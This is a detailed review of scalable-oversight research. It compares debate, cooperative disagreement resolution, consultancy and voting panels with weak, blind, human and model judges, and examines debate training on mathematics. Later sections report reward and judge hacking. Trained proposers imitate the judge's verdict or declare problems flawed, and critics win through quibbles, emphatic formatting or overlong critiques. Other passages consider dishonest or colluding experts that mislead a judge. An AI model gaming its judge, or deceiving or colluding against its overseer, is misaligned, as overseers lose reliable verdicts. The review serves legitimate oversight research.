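Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace debate with a protocol modelled on human mediation, in which a mediator helps two parties settle their disagreement instead of ruling on it. Both experts have the same goal, which is to find the right answer. The protocol, Disagreement Resolution, works like this:

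1. Two experts answer a question independently and give their reasons. They go on only if their answers differ.
2. Each expert reads the other's reasons and lists every point on which they conflict. The aim is to find the crux, which is the premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
3. For each conflict, the expert states who has the stronger argument, then updates its confidence.
4. The expert keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and writes out its reasons again.
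5. If the two answers now match, the discussion stops. If not, the experts repeat steps 2 to 4, for at most five turns.
6. The judge gives the final answer. It may reject an answer that both experts accept.

In one example, the experts had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and say which intermediate result they needed. GPT-4o answered 6. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. After reading each other's reasons, each switched to the other's answer, so they still disagreed. Then both switched back. On the third turn, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 and Claude kept it, having noticed that GPT-4o's calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left one 7 unused. The judge accepted 3/7.

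This success was partly luck. If GPT-4o had kept its answer on the first turn while Claude switched, they would have agreed on 6 and stopped. In a debate on the same puzzle, Claude raised the same objection, GPT-4o kept defending 6, and the judge again chose correctly.

### Results with weak judges

Jiang and colleagues used 620 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three sets of expert-level questions. They kept only questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right, so a judge picking an expert at random would score 50%. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In double consultancy, each expert argues for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments, and the judge reads both.

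| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better expert alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and dataset. In eight of those wins, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Both losses were small enough to be due to chance.

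Disagreement Resolution's 12.9-point advantage over debate is partly due to debate's poor results. Judges were no more accurate after a debate than chance, and less accurate than after reading two separate arguments (double consultancy). The debaters had no hidden text to quote and wrote only one version of each argument, unlike those in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Disagreement Resolution scored 5.1 points higher than double consultancy overall, but 2.8 points lower with GPT-4o and Claude.

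A judge who always believed the better expert would have scored 64.6%, more than under any of the protocols. To check whether the judge in Disagreement Resolution was just following that expert, Jiang and colleagues dropped questions until each expert was right about half the time. On the remaining questions, the average score over the 12 combinations was about 59% for Disagreement Resolution and 42% for debate. Always believing the same expert would have scored about 50%, so the discussions did more than steer the judge towards the better expert.

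### True consensus, false consensus and what the judge adds

A discussion can end with both experts right, both wrong or still in disagreement. Let T, F and D be the shares of discussions that end in each of these ways. Let a be how often the judge rejects an answer that both experts accept, and d how often it rejects both answers when they still disagree. When it does choose between two disputed answers, it picks the right one with probability q. Then

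accuracy ≈ (1 − a)T + (1 − d)qD

F does not appear because a judge that accepts a false consensus is wrong.

Suppose the experts agree on the right answer in 60% of discussions, agree on a wrong answer in 36% and disagree in 4%, and the judge always accepts one of their answers. A judge that settles the disagreements by coin toss scores 60 + 2 = 62%, and one that settles them perfectly scores 64%. In a debate, neither expert can concede, so the disagreement rate is 100%, and the same improvement in the judge would raise accuracy from 50% to 100%.

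The experiment was close to this example. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, only 12 of 619 discussions ended in disagreement, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the other 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the experts were right after talking to each other, and is weak evidence that the judge could check their reasoning.

If a and d are close to zero and q is the same in both protocols, cooperation beats debate when

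T / (T + F) > q

For cooperation to help more, the share of agreements that are right has to exceed the judge's accuracy in choosing between two opposing experts. A better judge raises q but hardly changes T or F, so cooperation should lose its advantage as judges improve. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern when they added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by their accuracy without help. Disagreement Resolution led debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. These results come from one pair of experts and 367 questions, so the reversal could be due to chance.

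On the hardest questions, the experts often agreed on a wrong answer. When GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, judges scored only about 38%, which means most of the models' agreements were wrong.

The experts' confidence was a poor indicator of this. Jiang and colleagues coded high, medium and low confidence as 75%, 50% and 25%, then calculated β, the average squared difference between an expert's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). An expert that is always highly confident and always wrong has a β of about 0.56. On turns that ended in a wrong answer, the four experts had values between 0.41 and 0.55.

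Jiang and colleagues also prove that cooperation beats debate for sufficiently weak judges if β is small. The proof guarantees that T is at least 1 − 8β, using the larger of the two experts' values of β. On their three-level scale, β cannot fall below 0.0625, so the guarantee cannot exceed 50%, and the measured results support cooperation more strongly than the theorem does.

### If an expert is dishonest

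Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow their instructions and reason reliably. They write that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to experts that don't.

A defender of debate would reply that adversarial roles are meant for experts that may be dishonest. In a debate, an honest expert has a reason to expose a lie, and its opponent cannot talk it into agreeing. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest expert only has to keep its answer until the honest one gives in. If the honest expert has a 20% chance of giving in on each turn, it has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of giving in within five turns. A judge like GPT-4o-mini would then almost certainly accept the false answer.

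This weakness may matter in practice, because GPT-4o changed its answer on 86% of its turns. It switched from the right answer to the wrong one on 36%.

In one test, Jiang and colleagues told one expert to make the other feel validated and to get it to adopt the first expert's position. Accuracy on GPQA changed by less than one point. This is mildly reassuring, but an expert told to be agreeable differs from one that knows the right answer and argues for a different one.

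*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that a simple debate assumes that both sides will really compete. Colluding experts could fake a debate as easily as an agreement. Rewarding each expert for beating the other is meant to prevent collusion, but Jiang and colleagues only prompted their models, without training them on any reward.

A related text-only study, *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), also favours collaboration over competition, though its collaborating models still made some overconfident claims. It suggests rewarding each message for how much information it adds about the right answer, not for how persuasive it is. That might discourage empty agreement, but it would require a reliable way to measure the information.

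### When the group's answer is the goal

Researchers use "multi-agent debate" to mean two things. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) distinguishes debate as a method of oversight from deliberation, in which models exchange reasons to reach a better answer.

A judged debate tests whether a limited judge can tell which expert is right when the experts keep opposing answers. In a discussion aimed at consensus, the models may revise their answers, and what matters is whether the group's final answer is right. That answer usually comes from a vote or another rule for combining answers, so a discussion can succeed without helping an overseer check anything. Disagreement Resolution falls between the two because it has a limited judge but is meant to leave that judge little to decide.

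Most cooperative work on images aims to improve the group's answer. In Zhang, Fan and colleagues' *GAM-Agent* (2025), for example, several models handle different parts of a visual task and a critic checks their claims. The system is set up as a non-zero-sum game, so one model can gain without another losing.

### A coordinator without the image

WISE, which Cherian and colleagues presented at an ICML workshop in June 2026, divides this work among three roles. Solvers see the image and propose answers. Reflectors, some of which may be text-only, mark each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain and explain why. An orchestrator, which does not see the image, summarises the criticism and writes questions that make the solvers look again at particular parts of the problem. The process repeats for up to eight rounds.

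Like a blind judge, the orchestrator can't see the image, but its job is easier. It has to ask useful questions, and the solvers go back to the image to answer them.

WISE weights the models' answers by adapting the Dawid–Skene method, which was developed to combine the judgments of people who make different kinds of mistakes. The method starts with provisional answers to all the problems and estimates how often each model confuses one option with another. It uses those error rates to revise the answers, then repeats both steps until the results settle. WISE estimates the reflectors' errors as well as the solvers'.

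Suppose the method estimates that one model is right 90% of the time on yes/no questions and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first model answers yes and the other two answer no. The yes answer favours yes by 9 to 1, and each no answer favours no by 1.5 to 1. Together they favour yes by 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, although a majority vote would choose no.

The calculation treats the models' errors as independent. If two models share a mistake, the method can take their agreement as a sign of accuracy and give less weight to the model that disagrees.

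Cherian and colleagues tested WISE on SMART-840, 840 problems from children's mathematics competitions. WISE scored 68.1% with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Gemma 3. The same models scored 62.0% with RECONCILE, an earlier method in which models discuss a question and report their confidence.

Most of the improvement seems to come from how WISE combines the answers. A plain majority vote over the answers from WISE discussions scored 63.9%, hardly more than the 63.2% that GPT-4.1 reached by voting among its own repeated answers. Weighting the answers added 4.2 points to the plain vote's score.

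Pairing different models also helped. On a harder set of software-generated puzzles, GPT-4.1 scored 17.7% alone and 18.2% in a discussion between copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 18.1% alone and 17.5% with copies of itself. The two models together scored 26.9%.

One comparison comes close to testing how useful a critic is when it can't see images. Accuracy on SMART-840 rose from 47.7% to 51.5% when two text-only models, rather than GPT-4o itself, checked GPT-4o's answers. Cherian and colleagues take this as evidence that models without vision help. But the gain came mainly from problems without images, where accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.6%. On problems with images, it rose only from 38.4% to 39.7%.

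### Agreeing for the same reason

Models that communicate only through text can pass along a visual mistake. *Visual Multi-Agent System* describes how one model's hallucination can grow as later models rely on the text they receive instead of the image. The models may end up agreeing because they have read the same false description.

*Seeing Before Agreeing* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement is more reliable when models rely on the same part of an image. Three vision-language models independently answered 300 questions about fine visual details and drew boxes around their evidence. Two boxes counted as matching if their overlap was more than 40% of the total area they covered. For example, two squares of the same size would match if one were shifted sideways by 40% of its width, but not by 50%.

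| Answers | Boxes | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | Match | 92 of 107 | 86.0% |
| All agree | Do not all match | 66 of 85 | 77.6% |
| Disagree, settled by vote | Do not all match | 57 of 108 | 52.8% |

The models' agreement was more reliable when their boxes matched, but the difference of about eight points has a standard error of nearly six, so it could be chance. It may also arise because questions about one obvious object are easier and produce matching boxes. Even when the models agreed and their boxes matched, they were wrong 14% of the time.

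Wang and colleagues built a system called EAGLE on this idea. Each model gives an answer, boxes and a short claim about what the boxes show. EAGLE accepts an answer immediately only if all three models agree on it, their boxes match and their claims are compatible. Otherwise, EAGLE shows each model the others' evidence, and each model re-examines the image and may revise its answer. If they still disagree, EAGLE picks the most popular answer for which the models that chose it share the same evidence. If no answer qualifies, it uses a vote.

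In one case, a model answered that a backpack was white because the model had drawn its box around a nearby white chair. After seeing the other models' boxes, it re-examined the image and changed its answer to grey. The box made the mistake easier to see than the answer "white" alone would have.

The next table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. All the group methods used the same three models.

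| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer | 66.3% |
| Discussion, then a judge | 69.1% |
| RECONCILE | 69.2% |
| Discussion, then a vote | 69.6% |
| DART | 70.2% |
| EAGLE | 72.7% |

On four of the benchmarks, replacing the boxes with written descriptions lowered EAGLE's average from 80.7% to 77.5%. This is better evidence for the boxes than the first test, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But sharing evidence did not always make the group better than its members. On V*Bench, which tests finding small details, one model scored 33.5% alone and EAGLE scored 33.0%.

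An overseer without the image could use part of this method. Boxes are sets of coordinates, so software can check whether they overlap, and EAGLE uses a small text-only model to compare the claims. In the debate about the umbrellas, this could show a blind judge whether the experts were looking at different umbrellas or describing the same ones differently, but not which expert was right.

*DART* (2025) uses disagreement to decide when to call outside tools, such as software that detects objects or reads text. These tools can make mistakes, but they are not used to argue for a side. A blind judge could use their output as evidence that does not come from either expert.

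### The missing comparison on images

Wang and colleagues ran the closest test on images, ending the same kind of discussion with either a vote or a judge. The judge did slightly worse than the vote, at 69.1% compared with 69.6%. But the judge could see the image, and the models could change their answers during the discussion, so the result is weak evidence about a blind judge hearing experts who defend fixed answers.

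The other experiments don't directly compare cooperation with competition either. Cherian and colleagues compared WISE with single models and other discussions, not with a judged debate. Adhikari and Lapata compared fixed-side debate with consultancy but did not let the experts cooperate. Fang and colleagues ran adversarial and collaborative debates, but on different datasets.

Adhikari and Lapata's disagreement sets would suit the missing test. After a debate, their blind judge sided with the right expert in roughly 70% of the cases where one expert was right. By the rule above, cooperation would do better only if more than about 70% of the experts' agreements were right. That might be possible, because the experts could look at the image again before changing their answers. But a blind judge could not tell whether an expert changed its answer because it looked again or because the other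 expert's description sounded convincing.

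## Do human judges gain more from debate than model judges?

Debate made human judges more accurate in two recent studies of text claims, while its effect on model judges varied by model. In the study with the sharpest contrast, people began with far more wrong answers than the models did, so the contrast does not show that people make better use of a debate. Nobody appears to have compared human and model judges using images.

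Irving and colleagues wanted people to judge debates but expected that they wouldn't have time to judge every one. They suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and checking its verdicts against people's on the same debates. The later experiments on images used language models or vision-language models as judges. If people respond to debates differently from these models, the results could overstate or understate how well human supervision would work. Kenton and colleagues also used model judges and listed a comparison with people as future work.

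### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and several colleagues from the 2025 study of debaters' beliefs examined judges' beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In their experiments, 507 people each judged a single debate or consultancy.

The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. For each, participants first chose between a broad true statement and a broad false one, for example about whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose correctly. They then chose between two narrower statements and gave their confidence. In one case, they had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s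 or funded research and dropped it as unviable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the narrower pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In consultancy, one copy defended an assigned statement. Participants then answered again.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
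| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy changed many minds, about equally in both directions, and raised average confidence by 16 points, compared with 10 for debate.

The debate group started ten points below the other group and finished about nine points above it. The standard error of the final difference is nearly eight points, so that difference alone could be due to chance. The debate group improved by about 19 points more than the other group, which is better evidence for debate, although its lower start left it more room to improve.

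Most of the improvement came from people who had chosen the false broad statement. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while that of the others rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Debate therefore weakened the effect of a mistaken belief but did not remove it, since these people's accuracy was still below the 50% expected from guessing. Neither change was significant on its own after correction for the number of tests.

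Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned about the topic as a whole. Another 89 people read a debate on one narrow question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

### How much was there to correct?

The models were much more accurate than the people before the debates. Five commercial models answered 85–93% of the narrow questions correctly without any instruction about what to believe. Debate significantly improved accuracy only for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

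Comparing changes in accuracy is misleading when judges start so far apart. If a is a judge's starting accuracy, g the share of its wrong answers that debate corrects and h the share of its right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)g − ah

A judge that starts with a high score has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. The published figures allow a calculation of g and h for each judge:

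| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

By this measure, people do not stand out. Three of the five models corrected a larger share of their mistakes, and none abandoned right answers more often. If people had started at 85.3%, like Claude Sonnet 4, and changed their minds at the rates in the table, their accuracy would have fallen to about 81.5%. If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at 41.3%, its accuracy would have risen to about 47%.

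These comparisons are rough because each model had only 14 to 30 wrong answers to correct, and the questions a strong model gets wrong may be unusually hard. Still, a good deal of the headline difference between people and models comes from how accurate each was at the start.

To make the starting points more alike, Carro and colleagues told the models which broad statement to believe, and that statement was false half the time. The models then started at 50–54%. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, both significant gains, while the other three hardly changed. However, the researchers also instructed each model to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

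Three small open models did badly for a clearer reason, which is that the order of the arguments strongly affected their answers. Without assigned beliefs, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and the other two models' accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points, which was not significant. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. If an experiment showed such a judge each debate in only one order, researchers could mistake the effect of order for an effect of the arguments' content.

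Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. Someone who doubts that supersonic airliners ever existed can learn about Concorde from the debate, whereas a large model has probably already read about it. A blind judge is more like the uninformed person, because it can't work out from general knowledge where the umbrellas are in a particular photograph. The weak results for model judges on science questions may therefore not carry over to debates about images.

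### Claims about COVID-19

People hold stronger opinions about COVID-19 than about mirror-image molecules. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics. These participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

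GPT-4o played every debater and consultant. It could cite reference sources, and judges could question it during three rounds. Unlike Carro's participants, these human judges each judged several claims, in a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
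| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges' final scores were 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. Debate itself raised both groups' scores by about seven points, but consultants misled mainstream judges more than sceptical ones.

Human judges could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent. A single consultant who contradicted a judge's initial answer persuaded the judge 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong. But among mainstream judges who had started with the right answer, wrong consultants persuaded about 60% to give it up.

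People also judged the reliability of their answers better after debate than after consultancy. Their Brier score, which measures errors in confidence in the same way as Jiang and colleagues' β, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Always giving a confidence of 50% would score 0.25, so people's confidence after debate was only slightly more informative than a constant 50%.

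Model judges did about as well as people on these claims. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, compared with 70.1% for people. For Qwen2.5-7B, debate beat consultancy by 19 points, nearly twice the difference for people, so small models are not always poor judges of debates. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when its prompt included a human participant's background and beliefs, which the debaters also knew. The comparison uses only final accuracy, so it doesn't measure how much the models already knew.

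GPT-4o and the human judges had similar accuracy but agreed on 67.9% of debated claims. Two judges with their accuracy would agree on about 58% if their mistakes were unrelated. A developer who used GPT-4o in place of human judges, as Irving and colleagues envisioned doing with a trained predictor, would get a different verdict from the human one on about one claim in three.

### When people can simply ask

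In both studies, consultants argued for assigned answers, which makes consultancy a weak baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two human studies with a stronger baseline, open consultancy, in which people consult a model much as ordinary users do. Showing people opposing arguments gave no overall advantage in its first study, and having a model guide their research gave none in its second.

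Those forms of help were simpler than a three-round debate, and the model was already highly accurate, so there was less to gain. But the result still limits what the other two studies can establish. They show that people benefit from hearing an opponent when an adviser may be arguing for a falsehood, but not that debate is better than asking a good model for its own answer.

### Panels of judges

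If one judge's beliefs can distort a verdict, several judges might correct one another. Carro and colleagues tested this using judgments people had already made. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted.

A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028). After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups out of 72 than the simple majority.

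As with majority-vote rewards in training, voting magnifies whatever tendency the individual answers have. If three people are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

A majority vote would be right 37% of the time when the average person's accuracy is 41.3%, and 61% of the time when it is 57.6%. Debate raised the average person's accuracy from below 50% to above it, and voting made that improvement look larger. The groups gained 19 points, compared with 13 for their individual members.

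Members' initial beliefs mattered even more than the voting rule. With weighted voting, groups reached 86.1% when most members had started with the correct broad belief and 44.4% when most had started with the mistaken one. An overseer who cannot check the answers may not know which kind of group they have.

In another experiment, small groups read a debate and then discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not further improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose by five points.

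No panel procedure significantly raised the accuracy of model judges from start to finish. With weighted voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 52.5% to 55.3%, and using seven copies did not reliably help. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave way to the majority whether or not the majority was right.

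Mixed panels did better in discussion. Panels of seven judges, drawn from five models and assigned different personalities, raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% as they talked. But their accuracy before the debate was 61.3%, so half of this gain only recovered what they had lost during the debate. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personalities together, so they cannot tell which mattered. The results suggest that adding copies of the same model to a blind judge would do little to correct a habit the copies share, such as trusting the more detailed description.

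### People who cannot see the image

The only human debates about unseen images appear to be the informal cat-or-dog games of 2018. Irving and colleagues left formal tests to future work, and none seems to have been published as of October 2026.

The closest experiment tests explanations from a single model, with no opposing model. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan et al., 2025) asked people whether a vision-language model had answered a question about an image correctly. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image. In one example, the model's answer is that a photograph shows noon, and its explanation cites a clock and the shadows. The explanation sounds sensible but never gives the time on the clock, and the correct answer is afternoon.

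Some participants also saw a score for the explanation, which combined two measurements. For the first, GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes/no questions about visual details and answered them from the image. The second measured how much better the explanation supported the chosen answer than the alternatives. On one set of questions, showing the product of the two raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and made them 15.4 points less likely to believe a wrong answer. He and colleagues excluded "unsure" responses from the accuracy calculation, so the improvement does not cover everyone who saw the scores.

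People who can't see the image can therefore make good use of a partial check on it. But this check comes from another model, which the overseer has to trust. Debate would instead rely on an opponent to point out the missing clock time.

A trial could give people the questions on which Adhikari and Lapata's experts disagreed. Some would answer from the question alone, some after reading the two experts' descriptions, some after questioning one expert and some after a debate. A final group would see the image, to show how much accuracy the others lost by not seeing it. Text-only models could judge the same transcripts, in both orders.

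The trial would need to record each judge's answer before and after the debate to separate corrected mistakes from abandoned right answers. It should also measure how often judges believe a wrong expert and how often they reject a right one, as He and colleagues did, and count "unsure" responses instead of dropping them. To test the effect of prior beliefs, half the images could show something people wouldn't expect, such as a small umbrella sheltering a larger one.

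An experiment comparing human and model judges would have to be larger than Carro's, in which 92 people judged debates. It would need about 350 independent judgments in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy.

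## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but neither Adhikari and Lapata nor Fang and colleagues trained their debaters on the judge's decisions in their experiments on images. In text-only experiments on mathematics, training debaters on a weaker judge's decisions made their answers more accurate. The training also taught them to exploit the judge, and the best result depended on a strict limit on how much critics could write.

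### What a reward for winning rewards

The recent training experiments use a proposer and a critic, as Elasky and colleagues did, but one side's gain is now the other's loss. If r is the judge's approval of the answer, from 0 to 1, the proposer receives r and the critic receives 1 − r. Because these rewards always add up to 1, the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game.

The proposer's average reward has the same formula as an expert's win rate in the blind-judge debates: sp + (1 − s)q, where s is how often the proposer is right, and p and q are how often the judge approves its right and wrong answers. If s is 70%, p is 90% and q is 30%, the average reward is 0.72. The proposer can raise it by getting more answers right, since replacing a wrong answer with a right one adds p − q, or 0.6, on average. It can also raise it by making wrong answers more convincing. If q rises to 80% while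 s falls to 60%, the average reward rises to 0.86, even though the proposer is right less often.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that this is a structural problem when a model trains on its own verdicts without correct answers to compare them against. Debate adds a critic that is rewarded for lowering q, but the same reward also encourages the critic to lower p by talking the judge out of right answers.

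### One training step

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model to play both roles. Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of prompted debaters. A training step that improves the critic goes like this:

1. The model, acting as proposer, writes one solution to a mathematics problem.
2. Acting as critic, it writes several alternative critiques of that solution.
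3. For each critique, the judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The share of votes for the solution becomes r. With six votes out of eight, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model using the critiques and their rewards. The judge stays fixed.

When a step trains the proposer instead, the model writes several solutions and one critique of each. Both roles reason privately first, and the judge sees only what they write afterwards.

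Suppose the solution is wrong and four critiques earn 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. Training then makes critiques like the first one more likely. The first critique earns 0.75 whether it pointed out a case that the solution missed or just sounded more confident.

### Early training on stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on questions about the QuALITY stories. Each question had two possible answers, and a debater had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong one. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses.

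Judges answered more accurately after hearing the trained debaters, whereas a 2023 attempt had produced no significant improvement. Arnesen and colleagues expected judges to reach better verdicts as debaters improved, as long as the debaters' skill at refuting arguments kept up with their skill at making them.

The result is encouraging for judges who lack information. But *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, explains that the debaters could use certified quotations from the story, an advantage that experts describing a photograph do not have. The experimenters also assigned the answers, so the result cannot show whether training made a model's own answers more accurate.

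### More accurate answers from a misled judge

Two later experiments let the proposer choose its own answer. One, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to criticize solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

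Training can make the proposer more accurate while the judge's verdicts get worse, because the proposer's incentive depends on the difference between p, the rate at which the judge accepts correct solutions, and q, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If harsh critiques reduce p from 90% to 40% and q from 30% to 10%, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but a correct solution still earns the proposer 0.3 more reward on average than a wrong one. The trained proposer could then be useful even though nobody should rely on the judge's verdicts.

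Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 model could already solve most of these problems. They think this is why the researchers artificially weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The published curves also come from a single random seed, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how much debate helps.

### Debate compared with AI feedback

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in a selective American competition for school students. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that but soon passed it.

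Their baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the judge reads the solution without a critique and its verdict is the reward. They also trained a model on the correct answers for comparison.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

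Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain at the peak is small. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas in the baseline it fell even though the reward kept rising. This stability matters more than the size of the gain because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so would not know when to stop training.

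Rising reward with falling accuracy is a sign of reward hacking, which here means judge hacking because the reward comes from a judge. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which shows how well the judge's verdicts match the correct answers. If the judge makes A right approvals, R right rejections, W wrong approvals and M mistaken rejections,

MCC = (AR − WM) / √[(A + W)(A + M)(R + W)(R + M)]

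Suppose a judge reviews 100 solutions, 70 of them correct. If it approves 65 correct solutions and 10 incorrect ones, its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is about 0.63. If the proposer becomes more persuasive and the judge approves 68 correct solutions and 25 incorrect ones, the approval rate rises from 75% to 93%, but the MCC falls to about 0.25. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

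*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports what it describes as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with training on AI feedback. The evidence comes from one family of models and one kind of task. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs and three baseline runs, and calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They note that this overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

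The learning rate may also have contributed. Kenton and colleagues set it four times lower for debate to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning could delay hacking even if the critic did nothing useful. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so they do not rule this out.

### How the players exploited the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to write text that imitated the judge's assessment, or to declare the problem flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such imitation. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

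When it faced a critic, the proposer did not learn to imitate the judge, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out real gaps, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. This happened even when the critic was instructed to be honest and confirm correct solutions, because the reward favored objections.

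In preliminary runs without a length limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

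Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic in principle. Developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic can argue like a lawyer who defends a client regardless of guilt. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton regret that the critic relied so much on emphatic formatting and demands instead of substance.

That defence would not cover Adhikari and Lapata's training method. They turn the judge's reasons into training text, so that text could include a critic's false statement about a photograph.

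### When the judge is weaker still

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The baseline then hacked the judge faster. Adding a critique helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critique helped more, bringing accuracy close to what debate achieved with the normal judge. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, and Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals by prompted debaters made no difference.

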